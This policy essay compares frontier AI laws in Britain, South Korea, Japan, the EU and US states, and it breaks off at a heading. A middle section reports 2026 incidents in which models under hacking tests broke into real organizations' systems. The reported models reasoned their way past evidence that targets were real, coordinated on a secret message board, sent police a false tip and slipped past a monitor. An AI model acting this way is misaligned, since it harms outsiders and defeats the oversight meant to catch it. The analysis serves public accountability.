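Britain's governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its election manifesto. More than a year after taking office, it had not introduced a bill, a delay criticized in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, but its proposals would also affect frontier developers. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee also objects that current law puts most responsibility on the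 organizations that use AI, while powerful developers can pass their liability on to customers.

Not everyone thought a new law was necessary. Britain's data protection regulator told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation," according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government's reply on November 20 similarly emphasized the role of existing specialist regulators. Relying on them is a reasonable answer for recruitment software that mishandles personal data, but a poor one for Calder's model, because no existing regulator has the power to find out before release whether the model helps people make weapons.

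The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop an unsafe model. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

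The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

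Keeping the regulator separate would help the institute remain a partner that engineers can tell about problems early. But this would work only if the regulator could see the institute's findings, and that might make developers more guarded with both.

With these powers, a British regulator could keep Calder's service off the British market until the company supplied its evidence, though it would struggle to pause a training run in California. Calder would then have to choose between cooperating and losing its British customers. If it published the model's weights elsewhere, people in Britain could still download them.

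### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, he told a committee of senior MPs that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes to have it agreed at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

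- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers that want independent evaluations. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

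He was responding partly to a letter from the institute. Its experts believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn what the models can do long after the developers do. The institute plans to propose standards, voluntary at first, for monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

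Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. The government has set no timetable for such a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and let ministers add further requirements. Burnham accepted that this bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. It would require a hospital to report a serious attack carried out with Calder's model, but its main duties are not aimed at companies like Calder.

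There is a good case for an international agreement, because developers offer the same models in many countries and common standards for tests and incident reports would save them from preparing different evidence for each government. Britain also has expertise to offer and working relations with the United States, the European Union and China.

The plan's weakness is that it depends on governments that may not want it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An agreement mild enough for Trump to sign might add little to the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul in 2024.

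Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to act before the 2027 summit. Britain could do so without giving up on the compact. A short law giving the institute a right to examine frontier models before their British release would not conflict with any of the four aims, and it would put one of them into effect in at least one country. Developers might respond by releasing models later in Britain or sharing less than they now do voluntarily. Those risks would be smaller if Britain used the same tests and deadlines as the EU.

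### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, together with a decree that fills in the details. Much of the act promotes the country's AI industry. Its regulatory part sets transparency rules for generative AI, stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as recruitment and lending, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI.

The third branch applies to systems trained with a total of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the same figure that American states use. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies may have to manage these systems' risks and protect users throughout the systems' lives, and report to the government on what they have done. A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and both sets of duties then apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

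Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. South Korea may have been the first single country to adopt such duties, but the EU's had applied since August 2025 and California's since January 1, 2026.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favors light regulation, criticizes the compute threshold as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It also objects that the reporting duties burden companies with process when the government should be looking at performance. Supporters of stricter rules could also object to the focus on process, because Calder might satisfy the law with a detailed plan and a punctual report even if its biological trial was too small to show anything.

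### Does the Korean threshold cover any model yet?

On compute alone, some models almost certainly meet the threshold for these duties. CSIS lists Grok 4, released in 2025, among the models above 10^26 operations, and the leading American developers can now perform that many in days. Chinese models released by October 2026 were below the threshold, so the duties probably apply mostly to American companies.

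It is harder to tell which models the Korean government treats as covered. Because developers rarely publish their training compute, the ministry has to rely on companies to identify themselves or answer its questions. A developer with a model near the threshold has little reason to identify itself.

### A local representative and a small fine

South Korea requires larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country, so that the ministry has someone within its jurisdiction to whom it can send questions and orders. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the requirement applies to companies with one trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea.

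These thresholds are based on a company's size, while the safety duties depend on a model's training compute. A startup with a very powerful model, little revenue and few Korean users could therefore be subject to the safety duties without needing a representative, and the ministry would have to pursue it abroad.

South Korea's fines are very small. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, a company can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $21,000, for failing to appoint a representative or tell users that a service relies on AI, or for disobeying a ministerial order to stop or correct a violation. OpenAI spends about that much on compute every 13 seconds. Breaching the safety duties is not itself on this list, so a company would be fined for a breach only if it ignored a ministry order to correct it.

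The government has put even these fines on hold. In September 2025 it was planning a period of guidance before imposing any, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry later set this grace period at a minimum of one year, so companies face no fines before late January 2027.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the law is mild by design. A mild law is defensible, because South Korea wants its own AI industry to grow and a new regulator can learn from companies' reports before deciding what to punish. The law may also change companies' conduct without large fines. A US government trade guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, tells American companies to assess their compliance before they launch a product in the country. Many will do so, since large companies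 generally prefer not to break the law where they have customers and staff.

The law is much weaker against a company that refuses to comply. If Calder appointed no representative, filed no report and ignored an order to correct this, the fines would total less than a junior employee's salary. The government could also order Calder to stop a violation, but the listed penalty for disobeying is the same 30 million won, which gives it little power to force the withdrawal of a model. In practice, it would have to rely on publicity, pressure from Calder's Korean business partners, or a stricter law. Unlike in Britain, Calder would be openly breaking a law, which might deter Korean banks and public bodies from buying from it.

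### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The act's main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The act has no compute threshold, required tests or fines.

The government relies on softer tools. It issues voluntary guidelines. It can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, then advise the companies involved. It can also publish its findings, including the names of companies that behaved badly. The act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. Older laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and crime, still apply.

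This approach was tested in January 2026, when people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards. The responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider other options, including legal ones, if X did not. X tightened its restrictions that month. Japan's request may have contributed, but several other governments were pressing X at the same time, and some had stronger powers.

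Publicity suits a case like that because the harm was visible and anyone could check whether X had fixed the problem. It would work much less well for Calder's model. Before the model's release, there would be no harm to investigate, and the evidence of danger would be in Calder's own files. Japan could ask for the files, test the public version of the model once it was available, and announce that Calder had refused to help. The announcement might worry a company that hoped to sell to Japanese ministries, banks and manufacturers. A developer that published its model's weights online and had no office or paying customers in Japan could ignore the request with almost no consequences.

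## The 2026 testing incidents and the official response

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated network. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models being tested had broken into the systems of real organizations. Most rules for frontier models take effect when a developer releases a model, but in these cases the harm came during testing.

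In a hacking test, the model carries out real attacks with its usual safeguards off, so outsiders are safe only if the testers have sealed the network off from the internet. Calder's biological trial did not carry this risk because it used a harmless stand-in procedure.

### Who disclosed what, and how soon

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in but did not name OpenAI, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible and had been looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three more break-ins, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

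| Published | Developer | Incident | Time since the event | Who else the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face | One to two weeks | European Commission, before publication |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Claude models broke into three organizations | More than three months for the earliest | The organizations, from July 27; European Commission, before publication |
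| September 9 | Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a fourth system | About eight months | Affected parties |
| October 9 | Anthropic | Less severe actions, some on US government websites | Almost three months in one case | White House, the agencies involved and Philadelphia police |

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN covered Meta's in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. On August 4, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

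OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but Anthropic's already had access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no connection. In the most serious of the three cases, according to Anthropic's July account, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

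In one of the October cases, a small Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18 about an unsolved homicide. The police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable," according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that these were part of the exercise.

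In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also admitted that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

The new assessment relied partly on experiments in which investigators restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models were given. Mythos 5 kept attacking when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. But that model continued in most of the reruns, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

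Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic stressed that the models never tried to hide what they had done, pursued no goals beyond their assigned tasks and did not work with other agents. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit its task eight times, but another setup error prevented it, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. But Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring tools would also have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's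 written reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic gave Congress a milder account, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it later retreated from this claim. Mowshowitz reprints Calvin's list of complaints with a reply from Amodei, who accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's original statement is defensible if "goals" means only the model's own goals, but it leaves out the recklessness and biased reasoning that lawmakers most needed to know about.

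### What outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyze the Hugging Face incident. They published 91 pages on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

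At least one important failure came earlier. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team had noticed the models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Because the outside review started in July, the public depends on OpenAI's account of why nobody escalated the May warning.

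Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. How much the public learns will depend on what METR can publish.

### No clear duty to report in the United States

California's SB 53, the only state frontier AI law in force that summer, probably did not require the developers to report the incidents. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and no developer disclosed any injuries.

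The closest match in the state reporting laws is the category for models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a secret message board, according to Fortune, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that breaking into a company to cheat on a test did not. Anthropic's cases fit even less well because the company found no concealment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that the state laws arguably did not apply, and that even if they had, they would have required companies to report very little.

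No federal agency was clearly responsible. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a system with no clear regulator and no transparent process. The classified federal review measures a model's hacking ability, not the security of the developer's own tests.

House Democrats were among the first to demand answers. On August 10, 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The lawmakers asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents, citing a Reuters report that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs the lawmakers had requested. Rep. Greg Casar's office called both replies insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security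 Lapses* (2026). Anthropic, for example, had not told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year.

As members of the minority party, the lawmakers could not force the companies to answer. When Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

In October, on the day Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused government websites, White House officials announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. This requirement went further than the September accord, in which companies had promised only controls against unintended hacking. But Congress has passed no frontier AI law that would penalize companies for violating it.

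Federal legislation might not fill the whole gap. The difficulty, according to Whitford (2026) in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, is serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte, Trahan and other lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act in the week before Anthropic's first disclosure, according to CFO Dive. Under the act, the government might learn of a case like the one involving Hugging Face and still be unable to halt the model, because the danger was not an imminent catastrophe.

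### Brussels asks questions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, so if the rule applied, it had until July 29 to report them. Both companies informed the European Commission before they went public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Whether they met the deadline depends on the day each company informed the Commission and, for OpenAI, on when it first suspected its own models.

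The Commission's inquiries became more formal in the autumn. On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the panel of independent scientists that advises on the AI Act. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

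KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. No one has yet formally accused the companies of breaking the Act.

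### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

Some lawyers conclude that the AI Act does not apply to models still under test, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official cited by Punto Informatico disagreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

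Under that interpretation, a developer would not know whether the Act covered a test until the test had gone wrong, when it would be too late to take the precautions the Act requires. Companies can fairly object that a legal duty should not depend on whether an accident happens.

The Commission's better argument is that the duties themselves cover risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It would also be odd for the law to require developers to provoke dangerous behavior in tests without covering whether they run those tests safely.

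The exemption may also cover some models more clearly than others. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that entered Hugging Face, to selected partners in June, so it would have trouble describing Sol as not yet on the market. The other model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's incidents happened in the tests it runs before release, so it has a stronger claim to the exemption than OpenAI has for Sol.

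The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before August 2, 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the organizations that Claude attacked happened before then. The Commission could answer that the duty to manage these risks continued after that date.

### The missing part of the safety frameworks

The companies' own frameworks required little protection for these tests. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical, but the company has to test a model before it can assign that rating. OpenAI said it would review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee after completing its investigation.

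Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyberattack threshold, and Google DeepMind requires safeguards against cyber misuse only for external deployment. Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. All three companies treat testing mainly as a way to measure danger, and their rules do little to address the danger that a test can create.

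Anthropic has since made changes outside its main policy. It monitors tests more thoroughly and has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also tests new models for the behavior it missed, with an exercise the models cannot solve without going out of bounds. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype. These measures are sensible, but a company can drop them more quietly than it can change a published framework.

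### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a good case that voluntary reporting worked. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start its own review two days later, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that same day. It found the three incidents on July 24, began notifying the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. A 72-hour reporting deadline would hardly have made it faster. Anthropic later published a less flattering account of its models, although no known legal order required it to. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the companies' dated corrections do not show that public reporting failed, because readers can see what changed and why. Strict penalties might have made both companies consult their lawyers first and publish less.

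But a victim, Hugging Face, made the first disclosure after detecting the intrusion, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep the matter private. The organizations that Claude attacked had to wait for Anthropic to search its records, and without the Hugging Face case Anthropic might not have looked for months. Its first search missed the January break-in. The companies also decided which logs to release, and OpenAI chose which week the outside reviewers would study.

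The longest delays came before the companies knew about the incidents, so a reporting deadline that begins with discovery would not have shortened them. To detect the incidents earlier, someone would have had to check that each test network was sealed and watch the tests as they ran. Anthropic acknowledges that these steps could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A law could require both steps from the first time a developer tests a capable model with its safeguards off, and could require prompt notice to anyone whose systems the model enters. Rules that begin at release come too late for such tests and would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

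## What the national models share and where they differ

Governments agree more about what frontier developers should do than about which developers the rules should cover. CSIS compared nine texts, including six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and found the same four duties in each. A developer must assess a model's severe risks, reduce them, describe how it does so in a safety framework, and publish at least part of that framework. The texts differ on which companies and dangers they cover, and few let anyone overrule a developer that decides to go ahead with a model.

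### The rules side by side

The table covers only rules that governments have adopted, so it leaves out the bills in Congress. For the EU and the three states, it largely follows a comparison by METR (2026).

| | Who is covered | Which risks count | Who tests | What the public sees | Who can stop a release | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, other systemic risks | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office can also test | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
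| California, New York, Illinois | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Developer; Illinois adds a compliance audit from 2028 | Redacted framework and a report on each new model | Nobody, on safety grounds | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
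| US federal review | Models the NSA designates | Cyberattacks | Government, if the developer agrees | Nothing required | Nobody under the order; export controls are a separate power | None for declining |
| China | Generative AI services open to the mainland public | Mostly political and social content | Developer, using a national standard | Registers of filed services | Regulators can suspend a service | Suspension, among other penalties |
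| Britain | Nobody, by law | Whatever the AI Security Institute chooses to test | The institute, if the developer agrees | Trend reports and some evaluations | Nobody | None |
| South Korea | Systems at or above 10^26 FLOP | Safety risks throughout a system's life | Developer | No required safety report | Ministry can order a violation to stop | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Japan | No threshold | Harm to people's rights and interests | No required tests | Government findings, sometimes with company names | Nobody | Bad publicity |

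The same event can count as an incident in one place and not in another. Suppose a model wrecks the control systems of a regional power grid, causing $400 million in damage but no injuries. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have two days to report it. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk covers damage only above $1 billion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites research that found this kind of mismatch in the harm categories, so setting the same reporting deadlines would not remove it.

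The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Developers sometimes refuse testing when it requires their consent. According to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, TIME confirmed in August 2025 that Google DeepMind did not give British testers access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. According to the same summary, New York's original bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final law does not include that power.

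CSIS notes that no authority could have forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos in April 2026, and another company might have released it. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the US government can stop a model in practice, but only by using a power that Congress did not design for this purpose.

### Two developers under every regime

Two hypothetical companies show how much a developer's obligations depend on each law's criteria for coverage. Developer A trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $5 billion a year and keeps the weights private. Developer B trained its model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $200 million a year and publishes the weights. Both are American companies with customers in Europe and Asia. B trains more efficiently, so the two models are about equally capable.

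Both fall under the EU's stricter rules, since A used 30 times the threshold and B used four times. Publishing the weights does not exempt B, because the law presumes that its model poses systemic risk. The Commission could fine A up to 3% of its revenue, or $150 million. For B, 3% would be only $6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead, which is more than 7% of its revenue. A recall would not reach copies of B's model that people had already downloaded.

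A has the full set of duties in California, New York and Illinois, though California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.02% of A's revenue. B has no duties because it used only 40% of the compute needed to qualify. If B had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, its revenue would still have been too low to require it to write a framework. It would only have had to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents.

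California's legislature recognized this gap in the findings of SB 53 (copy hosted by CalMatters), acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. According to CSIS, legislators dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would have required the attorney general to send them a proposal if such a risk appeared.

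The FRONTIER Act would also leave B out, and it would stop states from covering B themselves. Despite its size, A would fall below the top tier, which requires more than $5 billion in revenue. A company that earned exactly $5 billion would not need a review by a licensed verification organization, however much it spent on AI.

The US federal review is the only American process that could cover B, because it depends on what a model can do. If B's model is good enough at hacking, the director of the NSA can designate it regardless of compute. But the threshold is classified, so the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) points out. B could also refuse early access, in which case the NSA would get the model when everyone else did. A model that was dangerous only in biology would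 not qualify.

South Korea's safety duties apply to A but not to B. B would probably still need a representative in the country, because that requirement starts at about $7 million in AI revenue. Japan could investigate either company and publish its findings if improper use of the company's model harmed someone.

China's rules for public services don't depend on compute. If A offered a chatbot to the Chinese public, it would have to file the service and pass the content tests. If a Chinese company built a chatbot on B's weights, that company, not B, would have to file. If B were Chinese, the export controls proposed in October could cover its model because of the model's parameter count or a top-ten ranking, but they would automatically license the publication of the weights.

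Britain imposes no duties specific to frontier AI on either company. Its testers could examine B's model more thoroughly than A's because they could download its weights and remove its refusals, but by then anyone else could too.

B's successors may also stay below the EU's threshold. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains in *The Closing Window*, a company could match B's model after two years with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if it knew about the model.

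*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* traces the underlying problem to thresholds, which divide companies into separate groups even though most risks vary continuously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth will not help with an efficient developer like B, but a power to designate models would, especially if officials based it on capability tests and could use it before a developer published the weights. Smaller companies would face more uncertainty, but a short list of dangerous abilities and a deadline for each decision would limit it.

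### Why the laws all ask for a safety framework

One explanation is that the EU's rules spread abroad, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which critiques the theory, explains that companies often follow EU rules even where the law does not require it because they need access to the EU's large market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the three state laws are moving American regulation toward something comparable to the AI Act. It predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law.

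Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, who wrote the CSIS comparison, think the European and American texts evolved together. The same people worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of the Code's transparency group and helped write the California report. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same few companies commented on drafts in Europe and America. Many of the same civil society groups also took part, and some shared funders. Caroli and Mehta add that EU negotiators used the compute threshold in Biden's executive order as a benchmark.

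The dates support Caroli and Mehta. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained all four shared duties, almost a year before the EU published its Code. The states also kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and left out manipulation, one of the Code's four main risks.

Companies had adopted frameworks even earlier. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and SB 53's findings describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. Legislators could therefore require a framework without inventing a new system or asking leading companies to do something unfamiliar. This probably explains more of the convergence than either the EU's influence or the overlap in experts.

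The Brussels effect may matter more for what companies do once a law exists. OpenAI, for example, wrote one framework to meet both EU and Californian requirements. Evidence from privacy law suggests that such effects are uneven. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) studied 525 popular websites and found that they connected to about half as many trackers when researchers visited from Germany and Spain as from countries outside the EU. Only 28% showed cookie banners in every country. Companies seem to limit protections to Europe when that is easy. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, but a developer could very easily send its full Model Report only to Brussels. European rules on testing are therefore more likely than those on disclosure to benefit people elsewhere.

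Influence within the United States is easier to see. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's decision to align the RAISE Act with California's law a "Sacramento Effect." CSIS suggests that other states settled on California's mild law once it had passed. A shared template makes compliance cheaper, but it also repeats the template's gaps in each state that adopts it. CSIS calls the common measures a minimum that the parties could accept, and notes that the Global South was not represented.

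China, by contrast, developed its binding rules from controls on online content and has recently added ethics reviews. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, ten Chinese government departments issued a trial guideline in April 2026 that calls for ethics committees inside organizations that work on AI. Government departments must also organize expert reviews of high-risk work, such as systems that make their own decisions where safety is critical. The guideline could eventually cover some of the dangers that Western frameworks address, but it concerns ethics in general and sets no thresholds for weapons or hacking.

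### When companies write the thresholds

California can fine a developer for ignoring its own capability threshold, but it cannot tell the developer where to set that threshold. The developer therefore decides, in effect, how much danger the public should accept.

Governments have good reasons to involve companies closely. Company staff know the models best and can draw out abilities that outside testers might miss. Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, while California needs new legislation to change a definition. A test written into law in 2023 might be useless by now, whereas OpenAI could build a new hacking test as soon as the old one became too easy for GPT-6 Astra.

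But a company can also use this freedom to loosen a rule that has become inconvenient. Google DeepMind and xAI both loosened or dropped thresholds in 2025. California now requires companies to justify such changes, but no one has to approve the justification, and critics may lack the evidence to challenge it because companies can redact trade secrets.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the broader danger as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee it. The risk is greatest where technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

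The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 not to impose strict duties on models such as GPT-4 unless someone adapted them for particular uses. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic first objected and helped to change it, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

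SB 53 divided the companies less. Anthropic endorsed it, while the institute found no public position from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed it. Meta had fought New York's RAISE Act through several such groups. Companies can oppose a bill through trade groups, so their silence about it is weak evidence that they are neutral.

Later bills lost much of what companies had opposed, including bans on releasing dangerous models and, in California and New York, outside audits. The White House shortened the federal review after industry raised concerns about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Companies rarely had to accept a duty that most of them had fought, though lobbying may not have caused every change, since the two governors had objections of their own and Trump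 worried about competition with China.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as reported supporters of Illinois's audit bill, though it could not confirm this from official statements. If the report is right, OpenAI accepted in 2026 a form of outside checking that it had resisted two years earlier. The Illinois requirement is weaker than the one OpenAI resisted, however, because the auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe.

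### The limit that aviation sets

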